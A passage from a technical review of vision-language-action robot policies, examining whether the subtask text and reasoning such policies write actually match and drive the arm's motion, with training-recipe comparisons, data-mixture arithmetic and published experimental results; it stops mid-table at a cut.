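Supporters of insulation can best reply by pointing to this difference in scoring. An open gradient may teach the backbone to represent a handle's position more precisely while making it worse at distinguishing "spoon" from "trash". Tests with only one obvious task would show the improvement but not the damage.

Some of the critics' own results support this reply. When Xia and colleagues pretrained a policy on actions alone, it succeeded on 86.6% of reworded LIBERO-Plus instructions with a frozen backbone and 75.4% with an open gradient. In Hancock and colleagues' backbone-first row, the open gradient was no better when the backbone learned action tokens. Backbone-first training with action tokens is close to how π0.5 and MolmoAct2 were developed. In their staged driving experiments with action tokens, policies with an open gradient made similar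 or greater progress but had more at-fault collisions, which makes any extra progress worth little.

The reply has limits too. Xu and colleagues did test unfamiliar instructions, and letting the gradient through did no clear harm once they had pretrained the action expert. Driess and colleagues' evidence that stopping the gradient improves instruction following comes from ten episodes per policy, and they also found that image-and-text training reduces the advantage. An and colleagues reported a severe loss of instruction following, but with a heatmap head, not an action expert.

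On balance, a stop-gradient looks like a poor default for training both parts together from the start, at least when motor skill is the main goal. It seems to do much less harm when the backbone has already learned to predict actions. It is still unclear whether it protects instruction following enough to justify the remaining harm. Repeating Driess and colleagues' drawer task with several training runs and a few hundred episodes would probably settle more of the dispute than another benchmark with fixed instructions.

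### What an open gradient does to the text

An open gradient lets errors in motion change the activations that the language head uses to write, which could bring text and motion closer together. For example, if a policy learns from recordings in which the arm reaches for a plate and the subtask text is "pick up the plate", the text loss and the flow loss both train the backbone to represent the plate as the next target. If the two outputs come to depend on the same feature, a change in that feature should change both.

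Xia and colleagues found indirect evidence for a connection of this kind. They shuffled the written descriptions during pretraining so that each action chunk was paired with another chunk's description. Success fell from 72.3% to 65.8% on LIBERO-Plus and from 65.6% to 47.1% with a simulated WidowX arm. The words a backbone learns to write can therefore affect how well the arm moves, even if the arm never receives those words as input. But the shuffled text also gave the backbone contradictory training examples, which could hurt motion without any close link between particular words and movements. Their finished policies write no text while controlling the robot, so it isn't possible to measure how well their text matches their motion.

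Letting the gradient through could also make the text worse. The flow loss rewards activations that predict movement, whether or not they help the language head choose the right word. Allshire and colleagues trained their best policy's backbone only to predict actions. Nothing in that training preserved its ability to write, so the policy could become very good at loading a dish rack while losing the ability to describe a plate.

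Text and motion might agree more often because both have become wrong. For example, a policy asked for the spoon might write "trash" and grasp the trash. This could happen if the arms in the recordings usually reached for the nearest object, since the flow loss could strengthen the backbone's representation of that object until the language head starts to use it too.

None of these studies scored whether a policy's motion matched its own text. Hancock and colleagues came closest, because their driving policy writes a short rationale before the expert produces a trajectory. An automated judge compared each rationale with a reference. Letting the gradient through raised the share of acceptable rationales in ordinary scenes from 56.6% to 63.5% when both parts were trained together without action tokens, and it also improved the predicted trajectories. When either part was trained first, again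 without tokens, the trajectories still improved but the share of acceptable rationales fell slightly, from 63.0% to 61.3% in one case and from 62.0% to 61.2% in the other. These declines could easily be noise.

Separate scores for text and motion barely limit how often the two match. Suppose a policy is tested on 100 scenes, each with one correct behaviour, and it describes and performs that behaviour correctly 65 times each. Its text and motion agree in only 30 scenes if their mistakes never coincide, but in all 100 if the mistakes always coincide and the wrong text describes the wrong motion.

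## Training-data mixtures and loss weights

Whether or not the gradient is stopped, a training example can only teach the outputs for which it has a target. A captioned photograph has no motion target, so it produces no flow loss. Driess and colleagues handle this with two masks. One switches the loss for text and action tokens on or off at each token, and the other switches the flow loss on or off for each example. The mix of examples therefore determines how often a policy learns words and motion together and how often separately.

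### What each kind of example trains

The table shows which losses change which weights in a policy that learns action tokens as well as continuous motion. The backbone columns include the language head.

| Training example | Backbone, gradient open | Backbone, gradient stopped | Action expert, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioned web image | Text | Text | Nothing |
| Robot motion with instruction only | Action tokens and flow | Action tokens | Flow |
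| Robot motion with subtask label | Text, action tokens and flow | Text and action tokens | Flow |
| Subtask label alone | Text | Text | Nothing |

Captioned images improve the policy's text but don't train its action expert, because they contain no robot movements. Suppose web images teach the backbone to recognize a funnel, but no robot recording contains one. The policy may then correctly write "pick up the funnel" even though its expert has never been trained to move toward one. The arm might still reach for the funnel, because the expert reads the backbone's activations, which training on web images has changed, and the activations for a funnel may be similar enough to those for a cup in the robot recordings. But if the arm goes somewhere else, more training on web images gives the expert no example of the correct movement.

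A subtask label alone, such as the words "pick up the plate" paired with a picture of a counter, teaches the language head which step to write next. It has the same limit as the caption, although it describes what a robot should do.

Only training examples that pair motion with a subtask label contain both the words and the matching movement. If the action expert reads the label, it can learn that the recorded arm reaches for the plate after "pick up the plate" and for the cup after "pick up the cup". Otherwise, the pairing can link text and motion only through the activations that both outputs share.

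X Square Robot splits some of this pairing across separate examples. According to the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*, the company generated 12 million "bridge" samples from its robot recordings, including questions about the next step, and trained the model to answer them in text alone. Other examples contain the motion, with either the overall goal or a single step as the instruction. The same phrase can therefore be an output in one example and an input in another. Feeding the policy's text back in as its instruction connects the two kinds of training. Without that, the policy has been trained to produce motion from phrases that it never receives as instructions when it runs.

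### π0.5's data

π0.5 learned motion from about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks in roughly 100 homes, from fixed arms in other homes, and from many kinds of robots in laboratories. It learned text from web captions, questions and object locations, and from subtask labels that annotators added to the multi-step robot recordings. In the first training phase, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing household tasks.

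Black and colleagues attached the action expert after the first phase of 280,000 steps, so it trained for only the 80,000 steps of the second phase, or 22% of the total.

The second phase also left out the laboratory recordings, so the expert never trained on them, although the backbone had learned action tokens for laboratory tasks such as grinding coffee beans. Such a policy could describe a task sensibly, and even predict reasonable action tokens for it, when its expert had never trained on the movement. The later single-stage recipe presumably reduces this problem, since its expert trains alongside the backbone from the start.

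The second phase added examples in which people coached a robot through a task by giving it one subtask command at a time. Black and colleagues don't list these sessions among the second phase's motion data, so the sessions seem to train only the policy's text. But the coaches could watch the policy as they chose commands, so their phrases may fit what the arm can do better than labels on recordings of human-operated robots would.

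To find out which data mattered, Black and colleagues removed one source at a time and tested each policy ten times on each of four household tasks in mock rooms. Removing data from either the fixed arms or the laboratory robots lowered scores significantly, and removing both lowered them further. Removing the web data made no significant difference overall, but it made the robot worse at putting items in a drawer, a task that involves many kinds of objects. The robot did about as well as before at putting dishes in a sink.

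The web data mattered more in a separate test of instruction following. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot had to move whichever of five objects a person named. The researchers placed that object farther away than the others, and a policy that couldn't interpret the command would have chosen correctly only about 20% of the time. One version used kinds of objects absent from the robot data, including a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles. Removing web data significantly hurt performance on these unfamiliar objects, while removing the other robots' data hurt performance on both familiar and unfamiliar ones.

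This is good evidence that knowledge from web images can affect the arm's motion through the shared activations, even though those images never train the action expert. It doesn't show that the policy's motion improves as much as its text. Suppose web data raised the share of unfamiliar objects that the policy names correctly from 30% to 90%, and the share it reaches for correctly from 30% to 60%. Both abilities would have improved, but a 30-point gap would have opened between them.

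Black and colleagues trained policies on mobile-robot data from 3 to 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct training samples the same. Instruction following and task success both rose with the number of locations, and they rose faster for familiar kinds of objects. On the household tasks, the policy trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. But without all the other data sources, even a policy trained on data from the test homes did significantly worse.

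*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) similarly found that ordinary image-and-text data, descriptions of robot recordings and descriptions of videos of people all substantially improved instruction following and performance on unseen tasks. Descriptions of robot recordings helped less than the other two with recognizing unseen objects, presumably because they can only name what the robot's camera saw. Diverse image-and-text data and data from other robots didn't change performance in familiar conditions, so testing only on familiar tasks could have missed their value.

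The table-clearing test showed that policies rely more on web data to follow instructions when the action expert's gradient reaches the backbone than when it is blocked. Driess and colleagues hypothesize that the data protect the backbone from the expert's errors, so an insulated backbone needs less of that protection. It still needs the data to learn about new objects. When a mobile robot had to put unfamiliar objects in an open drawer, image-and-text training was particularly important for choosing the right object.

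### Batch ratios and loss weights

Engineers can give text more influence by including more text examples or by multiplying the text loss by a larger number. If a share p of training batches contains motion and the rest contain only text, the average gradient on an open backbone is

average gradient = p · g_motion + (1 − p) · λ · g_text

where λ is the weight on the text loss. Doubling the share of text batches, 1 − p, has the same effect on the second term as doubling λ. But a larger share of text batches leaves fewer batches to train the expert, while a larger λ doesn't.

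The robot policy *Rho* (2026) trains on a motion batch with probability 0.9 or an image-and-text batch with probability 0.1 at each update, and its text loss has a weight of 0.02. In 1,000 updates, the action expert trains on about 900 batches. If all the raw gradients were the same size, the roughly 100 text batches would together have as much influence as 100 × 0.02 = 2 motion batches.

Raising the weight to 0.04 would double that influence to 4 and leave the expert with 900 batches. Raising the number of text batches to 200 would also double it, but would leave the expert with 800 batches, 11% fewer. Increasing the influence tenfold through the batch ratio alone would use all 1,000 updates for text, leaving none for motion.

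More text batches give the model more distinct captions and questions, whereas a larger loss weight on text makes each existing one count for more. When an example has both a subtask label and a movement, only the loss weights can change the balance between them, not the batch ratio, because the two always arrive together.

The main recipes use very different settings. VLAFlow's entry is for the policy that learns to describe each movement.

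| Model | Text-only examples | Weight on text | Weight on action tokens | Weight on flow loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, first phase | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| π0.5, second phase | Yes | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Knowledge insulation | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wall-OSS-0.5 | 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Rho | 1 in 10 | 0.02 | Not used | 1 |
| VLAFlow | No | 0.1 | Not used | 1 |

How strongly each loss affects the model depends on its raw size as well as its weight. In Wall-OSS-0.5, the raw losses on text and action tokens are roughly 100 times as large as the flow loss. A weight of 0.01 on the token losses brings them to a similar size as the flow loss, which keeps token prediction from dominating training. Text and action tokens share this weight, so the 9:1 ratio of action to multimodal batches controls the balance between them.

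Knowledge insulation makes the choice of α, the weight on the flow loss, much less important. When gradients from the flow loss reach the backbone, α = 10 multiplies the loss's effect on both the backbone and the expert. With a stop-gradient, the flow loss trains only the expert, so α only rescales the expert's gradient. Driess and colleagues could therefore set α to 1 without balancing it against the text loss. Optimizers such as Adam, which adjust for the size of recent gradients, mostly cancel even this rescaling.

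With a fixed data ratio, the finished Wall-OSS-0.5 model still improved on some tests and got worse on others. It gained 21.8 points at locating objects and 11.0 at choosing where to place them, but lost 15.0 on the photograph questions of RealWorld VQA and 5.5 on ERQA, another question-answering test. The content of the multimodal tenth of the data probably mattered as much as its size, since the damage in the company's pilot runs occurred when there were too few bridge samples.

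Within the robot data, X Square Robot samples each group of recordings in proportion to the square root of its size, so a task with 10,000 recordings appears 10 times as often as a task with 100, instead of 100 times as often. This gives the action expert more practice on rare tasks, which the language head may already be able to describe from web data.

Xia and colleagues kept the data the same and varied a loss weight, though the loss was on predicted image features instead of text. They fine-tuned one pretrained policy with four different weights and tested each version on a simulated WidowX arm. Success was 74.2% with a weight of zero, 66.4% with 0.01, 74.5% with 0.1 and 70.6% with 1. Success did not rise or fall steadily with the weight, and some of the variation may be noise.

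### When the scene gives away the task

Pairing words with motion only helps if the words add something that the image doesn't already show. If every recording of a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", a policy can learn to open cabinets without reading the instruction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a bound on how much the instruction ℓ and the action a can reveal about each other once the policy has seen the images v:

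I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here I is the shared information and H is uncertainty, both measured in bits. If ten instructions are equally likely in a scene, H(ℓ | v) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If only one instruction occurs there, H(ℓ | v) is zero, so the instruction adds no information about the action.

To see how often this happens, Lian and colleagues trained a GR00T-style policy with all instructions hidden and compared it with a normally trained version. The table shows success rates in simulation.

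| Test | Instructions hidden | Instructions given |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tabletop tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-10 | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |
| SimplerEnv | Near 0% | 55.2% |

On RoboCasa, instructions raised the score by only about three points. On LIBERO-Goal, where the same arrangement of objects is used for several different tasks, success depended almost entirely on them. Without instructions, the score was 9.8%, about what a policy would get by always attempting the same one of the suite's ten tasks.

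These results show that many robot tests don't require language, but not that normally trained policies ignore it. The normal policy succeeded on 97.4% of LIBERO-Goal trials, which would be impossible without using the instruction. For SimplerEnv, both policies learned from recordings of real robots and were then tested in unfamiliar simulated scenes. The policy without instructions fitted its training data fairly well, with an action loss of 0.13 against the normal policy's 0.08, but almost never succeeded in simulation. Lian and colleagues consider this the key evidence that policies learn visual shortcuts. But the normal policy's 55.2% success rate suggests that it had learned to make some use of the words.

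A policy may use language in scenes where its training data required it and ignore language elsewhere. The same is true of subtask labels. If every counter in the recordings has one obvious next step, text and motion will agree on similar counters even if neither depends on the other. When a counter holds both a plate and a cup, the text may name one while the robot reaches for the other.

The training signal for reading the label can be small even when some scenes are ambiguous. In the earlier example with two cups, reading the label reduced the expert's error at pure noise from 1 to 0. If 5% of recordings contain such a choice and the image determines the action in the rest, reading the label reduces that error by only 0.05 on average.

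*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) identifies another imbalance. A recording with T frames provides T pairs of images and actions but usually only one instruction, and the paper argues mathematically that this biases policies towards relying on vision alone. Subtask labels should help a little because they give a long recording many phrases instead of one, but they won't help much if the image already makes each phrase obvious.

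Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more ambiguous scenes. For text-motion agreement, that could mean recording two movements at the same counter, one labeled "pick up the plate" and the other "pick up the cup", with each label matching its motion. The expert would have to use the label to predict both movements well.

They also propose a method for existing data, in which an extra loss rewards the model when its action features help it predict the instruction. Average success on SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. On a real arm picking up four kinds of vegetables, the method succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary policy. It isn't obvious why this works, because the model computes these action features from the images alone, so they can't contain anything about the instruction that the images don't. The method uses the person's instruction, so it doesn't teach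 the policy to act on text it has written itself.

### Shuffling the descriptions

If the pairing is useful only when an example's words match its motion, mismatching them should do harm. Xia and colleagues tested this by randomly swapping the descriptions within each training batch. They kept the images, instructions, movements, overall vocabulary and text-loss weight of 0.1 the same.

They also trained a policy on actions alone, which lets us separate the benefit of matching text from the harm of mismatched text. All three policies had an open gradient. The last two columns show results for the second robot in SimplerEnv, the first with images that resemble the real setting and the second with altered images.

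| Pretraining text | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | WidowX | RT-1, matched visuals | RT-1, altered visuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 68.8% | 65.9% | 68.2% | 55.5% |
| Matching descriptions | 97.2% | 72.3% | 65.6% | 74.6% | 59.2% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 97.0% | 65.8% | 47.1% | 73.2% | 33.3% |

Shuffling made almost no difference on standard LIBERO, where all three policies scored near the maximum. The largest drops were 18.5 points on WidowX and 25.9 on RT-1 with altered visuals. Xia and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning to write descriptions depends on each description matching its action, and that an arbitrary extra text loss wouldn't have the same effect.

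The experiment shows that mismatched text can badly damage a policy's motion, but the row without text gives weaker evidence that matching text improves it. On WidowX, matching descriptions were no better than none, so the whole 18.5-point drop looks like damage from wrong descriptions. On RT-1 with altered visuals, matching descriptions added less than 4 points, while shuffled ones subtracted 22. With matched visuals, however, even shuffled descriptions beat no text by 5 points.

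The descriptions also came from templates that the researchers filled in from the action chunk, so they should track the movement much more closely than a label such as "pick up the plate", which covers several seconds and many possible paths. Shuffling subtask labels might do less damage, especially if many examples in a batch share the same label.

### Does the mixture change text-motion divergence?

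None of these experiments measured how changing the data mixture affects how often the arm does what the policy has just written, and no published study appears to have done so. Black and colleagues varied the data sources but scored household tasks and obedience to a person's command, while Xia and colleagues varied how well the text matched the motion and scored task success.

*Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) measures divergence in Alpamayo, which drives cars, and InstructVLA, which controls robot arms. In one measurement, it finds the direction in the shared activations that most affects the action, then calculates what share of that direction's length lies among the directions that affect the text. The share was 1.87% in Alpamayo and 5.28% in InstructVLA, so most changes that would alter the action would barely affect the text. Because both models were already trained, these figures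 can't show whether a different mixture would have brought text and motion closer.

Researchers could test this directly by training policies on all of π0.5's robot recordings, with the subtask labels removed from none, half or nearly all of them. Each policy would write a subtask when shown a counter where several next steps are reasonable, and evaluators would record which object the arm reached for. Researchers could then train a second set of policies with different shares of web data but the same number of motion examples. More paired labels would probably increase agreement between text and motion, at least if the action expert takes the text as input. The effect of more web data is harder to predict, because it could improve the policy's text more quickly than its choice of object.

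## When text is written, and whether the action expert reads it

An action expert can learn to act on subtask text only if the text is part of its input. Policies built from very similar networks differ in what writes the text, when the text appears and whether the expert reads it. π0.5 writes a subtask before it moves. In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) trained policies to write reasoning that the action expert can't read when it computes the current movement.

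| System | What writes the text | When | Does the action expert read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | The same model | Before the motion | Yes |
| π0.7 | A separate copy of the model, or a person | In parallel with the motion | Yes, the latest text available |
| TacitVLA, tasks that need memory | The same model | While the arm is moving | Only for later chunks |
| TacitVLA, other tasks | Nothing | Never | No text to read |
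| GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor | Nothing | Never | No text to read |

The GR00T row is based on NVIDIA's deployment tutorial, where the loading program deletes the layers the model needs to write text. The action module still reads the person's instruction, but the policy writes no text to compare with its motion.

### Subtask first, motion second

Black and colleagues define π0.5 as a product of two probabilities. Let o be the camera images and joint positions, ℓ the person's command, s the subtask text and a the action chunk:

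π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(s | o, ℓ) · π(a | o, s)

The model first writes the subtask from the images and the command, then produces the motion from the images and the subtask. The command ℓ doesn't appear in the motion term, so if a person says "put away the dishes", those words should affect the arm only through a subtask such as "pick up the plate".

The same model computes both terms, but in separate passes because the inputs differ. It uses all four cameras to write the subtask, but produces motion from a different prompt and without the rear camera. The language head and the action expert therefore share the backbone's weights but work from different activations. This weakens one of the reasons to expect text and motion to agree. It also makes the text more important, because an object that only the rear camera can see can affect the next chunk of actions only through the text.

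The formula allows the motion to depend on o and s, but a trained network can still ignore s, in which case π(a | o, s) is the same for every subtask. As with any label, training discourages this only in scenes where several next steps are plausible.

π0.7 makes the subtask easier to ignore. Its prompt contains the overall command as well, as in "Task: peel vegetables. Subtask: pick up the peeler." An expert that disregarded the second sentence could still do what the person asked, so good instruction following is weaker evidence in π0.7 that the motion depends on the subtask text.

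### The arithmetic of unread text

Suppose there is a cup on each side of the robot, and the people who recorded the training data reached left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time. These are the same odds as in the earlier plate-and-cup example, so the mismatch rates are also the same if the action expert doesn't read the text. The text and motion disagree 48% of the time if the language head samples its word, and 40% of the time if it always writes "left", the more likely word. If the expert always followed the text, both rates would be zero.

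| How the model picks the word | Does the expert obey it? | Mismatch | Arm goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples it | No | 48% | 60% |
| Writes the likelier word | No | 40% | 60% |
| Samples it | Yes | 0% | 60% |
| Writes the likelier word | Yes | 0% | 100% |

When the text is sampled, the arm goes left 60% of the time whether or not the action expert reads it. You therefore can't distinguish the two policies by watching only the arm, or by comparing success scores if either cup counts as success. Always writing the more likely word does reveal the difference, because an arm that follows the text then stops going right.

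Real experts may fall in between. If an expert follows the text 75% of the time and otherwise selects an action independently of it at the usual odds, the mismatch rates fall to a quarter of their original values, 12% and 10%.

### Text from a separate model

π0.7 can take its subtasks from a high-level policy with the same architecture. Ai and colleagues first have a person coach the robot through a new task one step at a time. They then fine-tune π0.7 on those sessions to predict the next subtask from the robot's observations, the overall task and the earlier subtasks. The result is a second model with its own weights, so the network that writes "pick up the plate" and the network that moves the arm no longer share activations. The text can affect the arm only because the second network reads it.

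The subtask text can also influence the arm's motion through images. A world model, which Ai and colleagues built from a 14-billion-parameter image generator, uses the text to generate subgoal images for π0.7. π0.7 can then take both the text and the images as input.

The expert needs the words less when it has the images. Given a picture of the gripper holding a plate, it mostly has to work out how to get from the current view to that one. Ai and colleagues found that the model learned much faster with such images, and they included the images in only 25% of training examples. They also removed the subtask text from 30% of those examples, since the picture often conveys the same thing in more detail. If the world model receives the word "plate" but generates an image of the gripper around the cup, the arm may well take the cup. The text and the motion would then diverge even though the expert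 had followed its picture correctly.

In *τ0-VLA*, Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026) use more computation to choose the text. A high-level policy proposes a subtask and, if its confidence is low, considers several alternatives. A world model predicts the image each would lead to, a value model scores the results, and a final model writes the subtask that the low-level policy reads. On a milk-tea task, this search raised successes from 5 to 7 out of 10, but ten trials are too few to establish much. Choosing a better subtask is also different from making text and motion agree more closely. As Cai and colleagues note, a robot can execute the wrong subtask perfectly, in which case its text and motion match.

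Two models in Google's robots produce text. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, that gives the VLA a written instruction for each step. The VLA, Gemini Robotics 1.5, can also explain its own thinking, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* page lists both text and actions as the model's outputs. If the arm departs from the reasoning model's instruction, the VLA has failed to follow an instruction, but the system's text and motion have still diverged.

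Two successors have followed. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the first in July, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the current version in November. According to Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the model can explain its approach while performing an action. Google DeepMind doesn't state there whether the motion depends on the explanation, which could be a plan the robot is carrying out or a commentary that has no effect on the arm.

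### Stale text

Even if the action expert reads all the text, the text can be out of date. π0.5 predicts subtasks less often than it predicts motion. In π0.7, separate threads produce the text and subgoal images, and the expert uses the latest ones available when it starts an action chunk.

The timeline below uses π0.7's published interval of 0.5 seconds between chunks (25 commands at 50 Hz). The other timings are illustrative assumptions: the high-level policy processes camera images every 2 seconds and takes 0.5 seconds to write its text.

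| Time | What the arm does | Text on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Starts towards the plate | "pick up the plate" |
| 2.0 s | Closes the gripper, as the high-level policy takes a new image | "pick up the plate" |
| 2.2 s | Lifts the plate | "pick up the plate" |
| 2.5 s | Starts towards the sink | "pick up the plate", rewritten from the 2.0 s image |
| 4.0 s | Nears the sink, as the high-level policy takes a new image | "pick up the plate" |
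| 4.5 s | Lowers the plate | "put the plate in the sink" |

For 2.3 seconds, the screen shows a step that the robot has already finished. Four chunks start in that time, at 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 seconds, and the action expert reads the old text for each of them. In general, if the policy takes a camera image every T seconds and needs d seconds to write the text, the text on the screen can describe an image up to T + d seconds old, which is 2.5 seconds here.

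The arm in this example does well because it relies on the cameras instead of the outdated text. An action expert that followed the text might hold the plate above the counter until 4.5 seconds. So if the text is often late, training for speed and success can favor an expert that partly ignores it.

The text can also change before the motion does. π0.7's training covers delays of up to 0.24 seconds between starting to compute a chunk and executing it. If the subtask changes just after the expert starts computing a chunk, the expert starts on the next one 0.5 seconds later, and that chunk may take another 0.24 seconds to arrive. For up to 0.74 seconds, a person could read "pick up the spoon" while the arm was still reaching for the knife.

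π0.7 requests new subgoal images when the subtask changes or after 4 seconds, whichever comes first, and the robot keeps moving while the world model generates them. Until they are ready, the action expert may have new text but old images.

Some evidence suggests that the timing of these updates matters a lot. In *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning*, Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) used an outside language model to plan subtasks for a simulated household robot. A VLM checked whether each stage was complete, usually when the gripper or arm showed that a grasp or placement had just ended. When they made it check every 10 seconds instead, average task progress fell by 47% on 12 tasks. The VLM sometimes moved on before the robot had finished a stage, and sometimes failed to move on at all. Part of the drop came from wrong judgments rather than delay,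 since the gripper signal also determined which camera the VLM used.

### π0.5 with and without its subtasks

Black and colleagues tested how much π0.5 gains from writing subtasks. They compared seven arrangements on four household tasks, with about ten trials per task.

| Arrangement | Subtask text while the robot runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full π0.5 | The model's own | Best |
| Subtasks in training only | None | Second best |
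| Human expert | A person's | Below the full model |
| No coaching data | The model's own | Significantly worse than the full model |
| No web data | The model's own | Significantly worse than the full model |
| No subtasks at all | None | Significantly worse than the full model |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4's, guided by a list of common labels | Worst |

The second-best robot wrote no text and received the person's command directly, but it had been trained to predict subtasks. Black and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from learning to predict subtasks, with a smaller benefit from writing them at run time. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence that a policy acts on its text, because nearly the same policy did well without writing any.

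π0.5's expert does seem to use the text, though. The GPT-4 arrangement used the full model's motion stage and came last, behind the arrangement with no subtask text. If the text had no effect on the arm, unsuitable text shouldn't have made it do worse than no text. Waiting for GPT-4's answers might have slowed the robot, but the simplest explanation is that bad subtasks misdirect its motion.

Black and colleagues also report that subtask prediction is sometimes easily distracted, so the robot opens and closes a drawer several times while putting things away. The predicted text can cause this behavior only if the arm acts on it.

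The evaluators awarded points for steps such as picking up an item or closing the drawer, regardless of what the robot had written, so none of this shows how often the robot's text matched its actions.

The human expert's result is surprising, since people presumably choose sensible subtasks. One possible reason is that the model's phrases are closer to those in the action expert's training data. With about 40 trials per arrangement, some of the gap may also be noise.

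### Reasoning that the expert can't read

Lu and colleagues criticize the π0.5 comparison because it switches off the text in a model trained to condition on it. Such a model might do worse than one that had never relied on the text. They ran a cleaner test by training three policies on each of four simulated benchmarks:

- Explicit Reasoning writes its reasoning, and the action expert reads it before moving.
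- TacitVLA trains on the same sequences, but the attention mask hides the current reasoning from the expert.
- No Reasoning has the same architecture and never learns to write reasoning.

The table gives success rates, except for driving, which has its own score. Latency is the time from the camera images to a finished action chunk.

| Benchmark | No Reasoning | Explicit Reasoning | TacitVLA | Explicit latency | TacitVLA latency |
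|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME, counting tasks | 79.2% | 81.5% | 82.7% | 220 ms | 127 ms |
| RMBench, four memory tasks | 60.4% | 77.0% | 77.5% | 236–294 ms | 169–171 ms |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% | 497 ms | 147 ms |
| Driving | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% | 269 ms | 127 ms |

TacitVLA matched Explicit Reasoning on all four and was much faster. On LIBERO-Plus, the robot executes five commands in 250 ms, so a policy that needs 497 ms to produce them couldn't keep up with a real arm running at that rate.

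Lu and colleagues argue that reading the reasoning adds computation but no information, because the model writes it from the same images and instruction that the expert can already read. This is true of information about the scene, but when several movements are reasonable, a sampled sentence also contains a choice that the expert can't recover from the images. In the two-cup example, reading the word "left" reduces the mismatch from 48% to zero. Success rates don't measure this benefit if either cup is acceptable.

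The expert in Explicit Reasoning may still have used the text, even though a different expert, trained without access to it, scored equally well. The two policies may have solved the tasks in different ways, and the LIBERO-Plus results hint that they did. With changed camera angles, Explicit Reasoning succeeded 51.5% of the time and TacitVLA 42.2%, barely above the 41.0% of the policy without reasoning. With sensor noise, TacitVLA did better, at 60.0% to 51.1%. These differences roughly cancel in the average.

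It's hard to know how reliable these results are. The reported error bars cover repeated evaluations, not repeated training. On one group of RoboMME tasks, TacitVLA scored 37.8% and Explicit Reasoning scored 27.7%, even though no policy learned or wrote any reasoning for those tasks. The two versions used different loss weights, but a gap that large without any reasoning text suggests that individual results can vary a lot for reasons other than the text.

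TacitVLA can still write its reasoning after computing the movement, and Lu and colleagues suggest that this could make systems such as self-driving cars easier to interpret. A passenger could, for example, read why the car is changing lanes. But on tasks without memory, the explanation has no effect on the movement it describes. The two can match only because both are based on the same context, so in ambiguous scenes the explanation could be wrong as often as the unread text in the two-cup example.

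### Text as memory

The text clearly matters when it records something the cameras can't show. In RMBench's Press Button task, the robot reads two numbers on a table, presses one button as many times as the first number and another as many times as the second, then presses a third to confirm. The current camera image doesn't show how many presses have happened. The reasoning policies therefore keep a ledger, a running list of the subtasks they have written, and the action expert reads the earlier entries before each new action chunk.

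Without reasoning or a ledger, the policy succeeded 7.7% of the time. Explicit Reasoning reached 73.3% and TacitVLA 74.3%. On the other three RMBench tasks, all three policies were within about one percentage point of each other. Because the comparison adds the ledger and the reasoning training together, it can't separate their effects. Still, the pattern is strong evidence that the motion depends on earlier text when the action expert needs that text to keep count.

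TacitVLA writes each text entry while the arm is moving. On the RoboMME counting tasks, writing an entry takes 93 ms of the 800 ms that the arm spends on a chunk, so the entry is ready before the next chunk starts. The current movement depends on text written earlier, and the new entry affects only later movements.

Cai and colleagues found a similar effect when a robot cooked tomatoes and eggs. Salt is barely visible once it's in the pan, so policies that received only the overall command tended to add it repeatedly or leave it out. A high-level policy with a memory of completed steps resolved the ambiguity about whether salt had been added.

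The Press Button results also come close to measuring how often the text doesn't match what happened. TacitVLA's ledger had the correct number of presses in 99.7% of episodes, but the robot succeeded in only 74.3%. In every failure, the ledger was correct and the physical number of presses was wrong. So in about a quarter of episodes, a person reading the ledger would have wrongly believed that the robot had pressed the buttons correctly. Explicit Reasoning had equally accurate ledgers and a similar failure rate, so letting the expert read the current entry didn't help.

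Many of these failures may come from clumsy execution. A ledger entry names the subtask the robot is attempting and stays in the list even if the attempt fails. If the policy writes "press the left button" and the gripper misses, the entry names the right target but is wrong as a record of what the robot did. A person using the ledger to check the work would be misled whether the robot failed at the written subtask or attempted a different one.

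### What outsiders can test

Choe and colleagues report that the open-source release of π0.5 didn't include subtask prediction, which would be needed to count how often the arm carries out the subtasks π0.5 writes in ambiguous scenes. They used a separate language model to plan instead. Feeding that model's subtasks to a policy built on π0.5, without their motion planner, raised average task progress on the 12 tasks from about 0.14 to 0.20, where 1 means completing every goal.

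This suggests that outside text can influence a π0.5-based policy, but it tests instruction following, because another model wrote the text. To study text-motion divergence, an outside laboratory has to add the missing ability to write text, as *FineART* did by training policies to write subtasks. The results would then describe the retrained policy, which might use its text more or less than Physical Intelligence's original does.

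## Experiments that alter or remove the written text

A policy's text can match its motion even if the robot would have moved the same way without the text. To test for this, researchers hold the camera images and the person's instruction fixed, change the policy's text, and see whether the motion changes. In 2026 several groups ran such tests, some on policies that produce text and motion in one network and others on policies with a separate action expert.

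### How the test works

Suppose a person asks a robot to put away a plate and a cup that are on a counter. The policy writes "pick up the plate", and a researcher changes this to "pick up the cup" before the policy computes its motion. There are three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What the arm does | What the motion depends on |
|---|---|---|
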